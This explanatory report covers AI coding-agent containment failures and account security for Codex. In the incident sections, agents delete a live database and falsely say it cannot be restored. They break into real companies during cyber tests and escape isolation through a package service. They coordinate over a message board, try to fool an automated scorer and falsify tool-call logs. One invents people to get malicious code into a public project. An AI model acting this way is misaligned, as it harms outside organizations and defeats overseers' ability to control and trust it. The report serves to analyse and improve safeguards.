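Trajectory Labs tested Codex 0.144.5. Anthropic noted in August that OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review the week before, which could change the results. *Cyber-Capable Models and the Evaluation Containment Problem* (2026) reports that Codex 0.146.1, released on 5 August, gave Auto-review safer defaults for models with strong hacking abilities. This may be a different update, since it came out only two days before Anthropic's post. Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists version 0.169.0 on 13 November, so the 5.83% is for an old version. OpenAI does not appear to have published a response or a comparable figure for a newer version.

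Outside researchers have since looked for weaknesses in Codex without trying to measure an overall success rate. monika_j and Occhipinti examined its source code from the perspective of a misaligned agent and reported 11 attacks that could defeat the sandbox and Auto-review. OpenAI fixed several vulnerabilities after they shared their findings. The researchers recommend that a reviewer have full access to the evidence and be able to tell which text the agent controls. Auto-review's shortened transcript can omit evidence and leave it unclear which text the agent controls.

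METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofit AI safety groups, had access to OpenAI's internal code between 21 July and 11 August for a review of its monitoring system. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the groups found a potential way for Codex agents to bypass security restrictions and act with their users' full permissions. The article does not link this to Auto-review. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the groups had not verified the fixes when they published their summary in October.

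## Incidents in which the limits were missing or failed

A single incident can show that a limit failed in practice and what damage followed, but it can't be used to estimate how often attacks succeed, as a test like the one by Trajectory Labs can. In the three incidents below, agents damaged or broke into systems that nobody had meant them to touch. Replit had put no limit between its agent and a customer's live data. Anthropic believed that a test environment had no internet connection, but a misconfiguration had left one open. OpenAI had closed its test environment off from the internet, but its agents broke out. Each of these kinds of failure needs a different repair.

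### Replit's agent and the live database

Replit's AI agent builds and runs applications from descriptions in ordinary language. In July 2025, it deleted a live database belonging to SaaStr, a community for software businesses. SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, had been testing the agent and had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the running system.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable (SFist, 2025). The size of the loss is less certain. Fortune (2025) reports that the deleted data covered more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, but those figures come from Lemkin's own posts.

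Much of the coverage quoted the agent's statement that it had "panicked". A model generated that text after the event, so it is poor evidence of the cause. According to TechTarget, the agent also falsely claimed that the database could not be restored to an earlier version. A user who believed that might have given up on data that Replit could still restore.

SaaStr later explained that the agent had direct access to the production database, which held live business data, while it was still developing the application. Lemkin's team had not realized that the preview and development versions shared one database. The freeze existed only as instructions to the agent, including eleven warnings in capital letters, and nothing outside the model enforced it.

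The agent had much wider access than its task required. It could have developed the application with test data, and a credential limited to a test database would have prevented the deletion regardless of how the agent interpreted the freeze.

Masad offered Lemkin a refund and promised to separate development databases from production ones automatically. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, Replit soon had the separation in beta and planned to extend it to all users within weeks. The Stack reports that Replit was also working on a planning and chat mode in which the agent could not change the code. Replit would enforce that restriction, so users would not have to rely on asking the agent to leave the code alone.

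In its documentation, Replit now describes a separate production database for each published application. Its current system creates this database automatically if the development database contains data. Users with an older type of development database have to turn the option on when they publish, so some of them could still overlook it. Publishing also copies changes in the database's structure from development to production, so if the agent removes a column by mistake, the column could disappear from the live database too, unless the user notices before publishing.

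### Claude in a test environment with open internet access

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched the records of its own tests and found that six out of 141,006 runs had led to unauthorized access to the systems of three real organizations. It published the findings on 30 July 2026 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*.

All six were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional organization's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Irregular, an outside company, provided the test environment. Anthropic intended the environment to have no internet access and told Claude in the prompt that it had none. A misunderstanding between the two companies left access open, so Claude could reach the internet without bypassing any safeguards. The prompt also set no limits on where Claude could look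 for the data.

| Model | Runs | Harm | Response to signs that the systems were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Took credentials and user data from a company, and deleted records | Recognized that the company was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, and entered a security company's database | Concluded that it was in a simulation and continued |
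| Internal research model | 1 | Broke into one company's application | Eventually recognized that the target was real and stopped |

The July account did not mention the deleted records. Anthropic disclosed them in September, in a longer assessment that also reported a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January 2026. Anthropic had not found this incident earlier because its first search missed a set of runs with internet access. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious as these four.

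Nobody noticed the intrusions as they happened, and the two affected organizations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not detected them. In a follow-up letter, Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress criticized Anthropic for failing for roughly three months to notice the earliest incident then known, and said it saw no sign that the company's own systems would ever have caught the problem. The January incident went undetected for about seven months.

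In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because Claude kept describing the systems it found as simulated. In September, it changed its mind and concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 session with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model's actions hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal model may have stopped by chance, because it continued the attack in most reruns.

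A more accurate prompt would therefore not have been a sufficient repair. In Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company acknowledges that it had largely relied on one layer of protection, the configuration of the environment. It paused its cyber tests and made several changes before resuming them:

- A classifier now watches for attempts to leave the test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person.
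- High-risk internal cyber tests run in stronger isolation.
- Outside testers should keep the internet off by default, check the configuration before every evaluation and monitor the runs as they happen.
- Prompts should state boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") and not as descriptions of the environment, which may be wrong.

Checking the configuration each time addresses the original mistake most directly. Such mistakes may be common, since Anthropic also found various misconfigurations in its own sandboxes that models had used, though none led to a compromise outside the sandbox.

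Anthropic tested whether its existing safeguards would have caught the three incidents it disclosed in July. The cyber classifiers on one of its released models, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked all three, and the reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two. However, a new monitor that reads the model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing was real. Anthropic had tried to avoid this danger in auto mode by hiding the agent's prose from the reviewer. METR has agreed to investigate the four incidents independently.

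### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published on 26 August 2026, explains how agents that OpenAI was testing came to attack Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The tests measured how well GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model could find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran the agents in isolated containers without direct internet access and let them download software packages only from an internal service. It also meant to isolate the agents from one another.

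The agents used the package service to get around both limits. They exploited previously unknown flaws in it to reach the internet. They also used it to leave messages for one another, which at first required no flaw because OpenAI had given them a shared credential for the service. The separation between agents was therefore partly missing from the design.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what the agents did. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is Redwood Research's chief scientist. They found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Those 700 were at most a few percent of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched.

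Many of the agents that looked for a way to cheat had tasks that a mistake in the test had made impossible. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the models were looking for test answers in Hugging Face's datasets. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

Between 10 and 13 July, the agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that serve Hugging Face's datasets and gained full control of at least one production machine. They obtained credentials and some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. Agents also took control of parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or products.

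OpenAI had several chances to intervene earlier:

- *26 May.* Agents in training reached the internet through the package service. Around the same time, an internal team noticed messages between agents and some forbidden internet access.
- *27 June.* A monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to a cyber test. The on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the test.
- *5 July.* After the package service failed, staff found that someone or something had gained administrator access to it. They took the service offline, then restricted what agents could request and blocked the flaws they knew about.
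- *7 July.* OpenAI resumed the cyber tests. Agents reached the internet again the next day.
- *19 July.* Another alert led to the investigation that connected OpenAI's agents to Hugging Face. By then, Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response. The repair made on 5 and 6 July fixed particular flaws but left the agents connected to a complicated service, where they soon found another flaw. A second barrier that did not depend on the service might have stopped them.

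OpenAI later made broader changes. It removed the package service from this research environment and stopped training and running the research model that had driven most of the attack. High-risk code now has to run in virtual machines, with independent network controls at the sandbox and at the wider computing cluster. OpenAI also expanded its monitoring of models' reasoning. It expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

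OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company made that estimate after it knew what the agents had done, so the monitoring may be less reliable against new behaviour. In August, OpenAI was still building some of the other measures, including tools to shut down tests quickly.

The investigation by Wijk and colleagues did not cover OpenAI's planned repairs or the earlier incidents in training. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had asked for an analysis only of events between 7 and 13 July. Outsiders therefore have to rely on OpenAI's account of much of what it missed before then and of how well the repairs work. METR and Redwood later reviewed OpenAI's monitoring, but their access ended on 11 August, so they could not test repairs that OpenAI finished after that date.

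The investigation also found that agents had falsified records of tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, though only on a small scale. A company that uses logs to check on an agent needs to record them somewhere the agent cannot affect.

### AISI's 122 test runs

In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed a case in which no sandbox failed. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI had deliberately given agents open internet access for a cybersecurity exercise and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure the models' full abilities.

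In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people or organizations. AISI's totals give this breakdown:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to support its proposal. A human maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence that real-world harm resulted, but warns that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented harm.

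The 8% rate (10 of 122 runs) doesn't measure how often coding agents misbehave in normal use. AISI asked the models to solve a hacking challenge with the usual filters off, and didn't specifically tell them to avoid using the internet against real targets. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to treat the challenge as impossible to solve within the rules.

The runs were not independent either. Most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained activity, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. The total also depends on how often AISI used each model. If it had tested only the five models in the third row, it would have reported no unsanctioned actions.

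In Anthropic's July figures, the rate was six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500, compared with one in 12 at AISI. Both sets of tests included Mythos 5 and asked models to attack. Much of the difference is probably because AISI counted runs of one exercise in which the internet was always available, while Anthropic counted every run in which it thought Claude could have obtained access.

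Incidents in ordinary products give even less information about frequency. Replit did not say in its public account of the deletion how many other sessions had access to live data, or in how many of them the agent left the data alone. Companies rarely report when a limit worked, and they may not notice every failure. Anthropic found its incidents only because it went back through old transcripts, so a company that reports none may not have looked.

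### Cyber tests and ordinary coding work

Testers have to let a model attack to measure how well it can do so, which leaves containment as the main protection, whereas products usually have additional safeguards. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that Codex's normal instructions and harness could reduce attacks on systems outside the test's scope by more than 99%. It also found that Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each Hugging Face run it tested. These are the company's own results, and they do not show how often the safeguards would work in a developer's project.

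In some respects, though, a developer's computer is more exposed than a test environment. Under Claude Code's default settings, commands can reach the developer's real files and credentials as well as the internet, which was also reachable in AISI's exercise. Replit's agent needed no hacking skill to delete a live database because it already had access. Most developers' situation is closer to that case than to the attack on Hugging Face.

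Ordinary tasks can also lead to attempts to get around a limit. In May, during training at OpenAI, an agent received a spreadsheet task that required files it could reach only through the internet. Nobody had asked it to attack anything, but it tried to get online through the package service and failed. The agent in Anthropic's internal log that searched for other credentials was responding to a similar obstacle, a login error.

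AISI and Anthropic now want testers to check that a task is solvable before giving it to an agent. Developers can similarly make sure that the agent has what it needs and tell it to stop and report if something is missing. In the web shop, a test database would give the agent less reason to look for the real password.

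## Hardware security keys for OpenAI accounts

In each of the incidents above, the people who started the agents were authorized to use them. An intruder who signs in to a developer's account creates a different danger. The intruder could read old conversations, start new tasks and have Codex change code in connected repositories. To guard against this, OpenAI now offers a stricter sign-in option, and it requires a hardware security key from individuals to whom it gives looser safeguards for cybersecurity work.

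### How a security key signs in

A passkey is a sign-in credential made of a matching pair of cryptographic keys. The website stores the public key, and the user keeps the private key. A hardware security key is a small device that holds the private key and signs only when somebody touches it. OpenAI follows the same standards as Google, Microsoft and GitHub. Help Net Security's *ChatGPT advanced account security adds passkeys and hardware keys* names these standards as FIDO2 and WebAuthn. WebAuthn governs what passes between the website and the browser.

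The first step below happens once, and the others happen at every sign-in.

1. *Registration.* The site sends the browser its name and a random number. The user touches the device, which creates a key pair for that site alone. The site receives the public key and stores it.

2. *Challenge.* When the user wants to sign in, the site sends a new random number. It accepts each number only once, so a recording of an earlier sign-in is useless.

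3. *Address check.* The browser compares the site name in the request with the address of the page it has loaded. If they do not match, it refuses the request.

4. *Touch.* The device finds its credential for that site and waits for a touch. The site can also ask for a PIN or fingerprint, which stops a thief who has only the device.

5. *Signature.* The device signs the message and the browser sends the result to the site.

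6. *Verification.* The site checks the signature with the public key. It also confirms that the message contains the number it sent and its own address.

The signature in the fifth step has this form, where ‖ joins two pieces of data and SHA-256 is a function that turns data of any length into a short fingerprint:

signature = Sign(private key, device data ‖ SHA-256(browser data))

The browser data contain the challenge and the address of the page. The device data contain a hash of the site's name and a flag showing that somebody touched the key.

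Suppose an email sends the web shop's developer to a copy of OpenAI's sign-in page at another address. If the developer enters a password and a texted code, the attacker can pass both to the real site within seconds. The FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind the standards, calls this an adversary-in-the-middle attack. A passkey blocks this attack even if the developer doesn't notice the wrong address, because the browser won't request OpenAI's credential for that page. If the attacker forwards a genuine challenge from OpenAI, any response signed on the fake page would include the fake address, and OpenAI would reject it.

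Synced passkeys protect against fake sites as well as hardware-bound passkeys do. A password manager or cloud account copies a synced passkey to the user's other devices, so the user still has it after losing a phone, but an attacker who gets into the cloud account may be able to copy it too. A hardware-bound passkey cannot leave its device, so nobody can copy it remotely and the owner cannot back it up.

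### Advanced Account Security

A passkey adds little protection if an attacker with access to the user's email can reset the account. OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026), published on 30 April, announced an optional setting that turns off password sign-in and recovery by email or text message. Users sign in with passkeys or security keys instead. The setting covers Codex as well as ChatGPT because both use the same login.

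The setting also shortens sessions (how long a device stays signed in), although OpenAI does not give their new length. Users receive an email alert when somebody signs in, and can see their active sessions and end any of them. OpenAI also stops using their conversations to train its models.

To enrol, a user needs two secure sign-in methods, at least one of which must work across devices. Neither has to be a hardware key. A user can enrol with two passkeys if at least one works across devices, according to OpenAI's guide to the setting, *Advanced Account Security*.

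Many people who use Codex at work cannot enrol, because OpenAI does not offer the setting for accounts that a company manages or accounts on an email domain that a company has claimed. If a personal account later comes under a company's management, OpenAI may turn the setting off. Developers who cannot enrol depend on their employer's single sign-on (one company login for many services), which may or may not use passkeys.

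### The rule for Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI normally blocks many requests that could help a hacker, including some that security staff need to make. Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme relaxes these limits for people it has vetted. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, individual applicants have their government identity documents checked, along with other signals such as the health of their device. This check establishes who opened the account, and the passkey is meant to ensure that the same person keeps using it.

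OpenAI tightened the sign-in rule for individual members in stages:

| Deadline | What OpenAI required |
|---|---|
| 1 June 2026 | Advanced Account Security, with any passkeys it accepts |
| 1 September 2026 | Advanced Account Security with hardware-backed passkeys |
| 1 October 2026 | The date in OpenAI's current guide for existing members to meet the hardware-key rule |

The September date comes from OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), published on 9 July, which said that members who missed it would return to default access. OpenAI's current troubleshooting guide gives existing members until 1 October but doesn't explain the difference. OpenAI may have extended their deadline.

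Yubico, which makes security keys and sells OpenAI's users a discounted pair, has described the rule more broadly than OpenAI does. Yubico (2026) announced on 1 September that the mandate had begun for all members of the programme, but OpenAI applies it only to individuals. Before the June deadline, Yubico said in a statement quoted in Help Net Security's *OpenAI requires stronger authentication for users of its most powerful AI models* that hardware-backed passkeys were "no longer optional", although OpenAI's June rule also accepted software passkeys.

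### What the current rule checks

OpenAI now calls the programme Daybreak Access. To qualify, an individual needs a paid plan and at least one security key whose model has current FIDO2 certification. A passkey saved on a phone, on a computer or in a password manager does not count. OpenAI checks the key's model through attestation, in which the key supplies signed information about its model during registration. Two TrustKey models are currently ineligible.

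A member must own a qualifying key but does not have to use it at every sign-in, because the second sign-in method can be an ordinary passkey. If that passkey syncs through a cloud account, an attacker who takes over the cloud account may be able to sign in without a hardware key. The rule therefore guarantees protection against fake sites, which every passkey provides, but not against this kind of takeover. For protection against both, a member has to register two hardware keys and remove any synced passkeys.

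Yubico's *OpenAI mandates hardware-backed passkeys for Trusted Access Cyber members* argues that the rule makes compromised accounts harder to create and resell. The argument is sound for stolen accounts, since a criminal can no longer sell a working password, but weaker for accounts whose owners cooperate, because an owner can register the buyer's passkey as the second method. One device can also hold passkeys for many accounts, so the identity check is probably a bigger obstacle to a fraudster than the key.

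In April, OpenAI let organizations attest that their single sign-on included phishing-resistant authentication instead of using Advanced Account Security. OpenAI can check an individual's key directly, but an attestation is the organization's own statement. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* tells organizations in Daybreak Red, the higher of the two access tiers, to enforce single sign-on wherever they use it. Single sign-on alone would not protect employees from a fake sign-in site if they could still sign in with a password and a texted code.

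Organizations have the most powerful cyber access OpenAI offers. Individuals can apply only for the lower tier, Daybreak Blue, apart from a few existing exceptions. Blue loosens the safeguards on GPT-6 Sol, for example, but not on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's most detailed sign-in rule therefore protects individual accounts, which mostly lack the strongest access.

### Evidence on account takeover

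The main measurement of how well sign-in checks stop hijackers is seven years old. Doerfler and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover*, studied more than 350,000 real attempts to hijack Google accounts. Google asks for extra proof when a sign-in looks suspicious, and the researchers measured how often each of 14 kinds of challenge stopped the hijacker. Google's summary of the work gives these rates:

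| Challenge | Automated attacks stopped | Bulk phishing stopped | Targeted attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code sent by text message | 100% | 96% | 76% |
| Prompt on the user's phone | 100% | 99% | 90% |

Google also reported that no user who relied only on security keys fell victim to targeted phishing during the study. The summary does not include the number of these users whom attackers targeted. If it was 30, the true success rate of such attacks could still be as high as about 10%. People who chose security keys in 2019 were probably also more careful than average.

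The figures may now overstate how well texted codes protect accounts, because attackers have better tools for relaying them. The study also predates synced passkeys. Most importantly, it covers only attempts to sign in, not the theft of a session that is already open.

*The mechanics of a sophisticated phishing scam and how we stopped it* (2022) describes a later attack on Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. At least 76 employees received text messages leading to a fake sign-in page, and three entered their passwords. The attackers could not use the passwords because signing in also required a security key, which checks the site's address. Another company, Twilio, suffered a very similar attack at about the same time, and the attackers got into its systems. The Cloudflare case is a single attack reported by the company that withstood it, but it tested the same mechanism that OpenAI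 uses.

There is much less data on AI accounts. In 2023, the security company Group-IB reported that stolen data traded among criminals included ChatGPT credentials saved on 101,134 infected devices. This shows that thieves had the passwords, but not how many accounts they entered. OpenAI does not appear to have published takeover rates for ChatGPT or Codex, either overall or for people with Advanced Account Security.

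OpenAI could compare takeovers among the same members before and after each Trusted Access deadline, if takeovers are common enough to count. This would be better than comparing enrolled accounts with others, which would be misleading because OpenAI designed the setting for people at higher risk of attack.

### Yubico's "circuit breaker"

Yubico's *OpenAI’s Advanced Account Security program* calls the security key a "Human-in-the-Loop circuit breaker" for Codex users and says that a tap binds the user's "physical intent to the AI’s execution context". Yubico reports no test of this, and the key's signature does not support it. The signed message contains OpenAI's challenge, the page's address and a record of the touch, but not the agent's task, its permission profile or any command.

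In the web shop, the developer might touch the key to sign in at nine and ask Codex to fix the date test. Codex could then make hundreds of tool calls without another touch. If it tried to push a bad change at noon, the key would not stop it, because a sign-in key has no information about what the agent is doing. Pulling the key out of the laptop would not end the session either.

Shorter sessions come closest to what Yubico describes. Yubico notes that people who run long agent sessions will have to sign in again more often. OpenAI does not say whether a running Codex task stops when the sign-in expires. Even if the task did stop, it would do so at a fixed time, regardless of whether the agent was about to read a file or delete a database.

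### Stolen sessions and API keys

After a user signs in, the site gives the browser or program a token, a piece of data that stands in for the sign-in until the session ends. Codex saves its login details on the developer's computer so the developer does not have to sign in for each task. Malware that copies a working token may be able to use the account without the security key. Yubico, which sells security keys, calls such session hijacking a persistent threat.

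Advanced Account Security reduces this danger by ending sessions sooner and letting users close them remotely. Its protection also depends on whether an intruder in an open session can turn the setting off, which would restore password sign-in and email recovery. OpenAI's guide says that users "may be asked" to complete a secure sign-in before turning it off. An intruder with only a stolen session cannot disable the setting if OpenAI always requires a new touch of the security key at that point, but otherwise could turn temporary access into lasting access.

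The agent's commands can also expose the token. Under Codex's `:workspace` profile, a hostile package might read the file containing the saved login details, as well as the developer's private keys. The security key doesn't protect against this, but a deny rule for that file would, as would storing the login in the operating system's protected credential store.

An API key is a secret string that lets a program use OpenAI's models, and a developer can sign in to Codex with one instead of a ChatGPT account. Anyone who copies the string can normally use it without touching a security key. By default, the API for GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's most restricted cyber model, accepts requests only from approved network addresses. For other API keys, developers have to rely on storing them carefully, limiting their project permissions and replacing them quickly after a leak. They can also keep these keys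 outside the sandbox, as Anthropic does with credentials.

### Requiring a touch for each signature

A security key can control individual actions if each one requires the key's signature. SSH can identify a developer to a Git server with a key pair, and OpenSSH, a widely used version, has supported private keys on FIDO devices since 2020. If the web shop's repository accepts only such a key, every new connection needs a touch. When the agent tries to push its change, the device blinks, and the push fails unless someone touches it.

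Git can also sign each commit (a recorded set of changes) with a hardware security key, so colleagues can check that the commit came from somebody who had the device. Signing alone blocks nothing, so requiring a touch on the key restricts what can be pushed only if the hosting service rejects unsigned commits.

A security key that must be touched before a push restricts the agent much more directly than a sign-in key does. The device enforces the touch, so a planted instruction or a careless allow rule cannot substitute for it. An approval prompt, by contrast, disappears when the user turns permission checks off. An agent running overnight with no one there to touch the key cannot push at all.

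The control covers only actions that need that key. If the computer also stores an access token for the hosting service, the agent could push over HTTPS without a touch. Some settings let one touch cover several actions, for example by keeping an SSH connection open for later commands. OpenSSH can also create keys that need no touch, which work if the server permits them. Developers should therefore confirm that a push fails when nobody touches the key.

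Most security keys have no screen, so the developer sees a blinking light but not the repository or the changes awaiting a signature. Malware could exploit this by making its own request when the developer expects a legitimate one. The touch proves that a person was present, but not that they understood and wanted the action.

Developers who have to touch the key repeatedly would probably start doing it out of habit. Nobody appears to have measured this with coding agents, but a blinking light gives less information than the approval prompts that Anthropic's testers mostly accepted without noticing the danger. An agent that makes 40 commits in a day would need 40 touches. Rewriting a branch's history can require a new signature on each commit, which adds many touches in quick succession without giving the developer anything new to review.

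It would be better to require a touch only for rare actions with lasting effects. The agent could commit freely to its own branch, using a credential that cannot write to the main branch. The developer would then read the combined change and touch the key once to publish it. In the web shop, that might mean two or three touches a day. This approach would still depend on the developer actually reading the change, and it would not prevent harm inside the workspace.

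### The risk of lockout

Advanced Account Security's protections against hijackers can also lock out the account's owner. A user who loses every sign-in method can get back in only with a recovery key, a single-use code that OpenAI issues during enrolment. After the user enters a valid key, OpenAI waits 48 hours before unlocking the account. OpenAI's support staff cannot reset the password or add a new sign-in method, so a user who has also lost the recovery keys may lose the account permanently.

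OpenAI refuses to help because support staff who could bypass the rules for an account's owner could also be tricked into doing so by an impostor. The 48-hour wait also gives the owner some chance to notice an attack by a thief who has found a recovery key. But a security researcher who loses a key during an emergency could be without the account for two days.

Doerfler and colleagues found that 52% of a sample of 1.2 million legitimate users failed to sign in when they faced a challenge, although 97% got into their accounts within a short period. Those users had fallbacks that Advanced Account Security removes, but they were less prepared for a challenge than someone who has just registered two passkeys and saved recovery keys. The 52% is therefore not an estimate of lockouts under OpenAI's setting.

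A second key helps most if the owner keeps it apart from the first. Suppose each key has a 5% chance of getting lost in a year. If the losses are independent, the chance of losing both is 0.25%. If both keys are in the same laptop bag, it is close to 5%. Yubico's discounted pair includes a small key designed to stay in the laptop, so a thief who takes the laptop also gets that key. The other key and a printed copy of the recovery keys should be kept away from the laptop.

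Daybreak members are less free to turn off Advanced Account Security. They can lose their access if they do, or if they no longer have a qualifying key on the account. To regain it, they have to correct the problem, verify their identity again and wait for a new review, which OpenAI may refuse. Starting account recovery does not by itself remove access, so a member who loses a device should recover with another registered key or a recovery key before changing any settings.

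For other developers, the setting is optional, and its value depends on what an intruder could do with the account. A developer whose Codex account can change the web shop's live code has good reason to accept the stricter recovery rules. Someone who uses Codex only for a hobby project and often misplaces things may be more likely to lose the account by getting locked out than through an attack.
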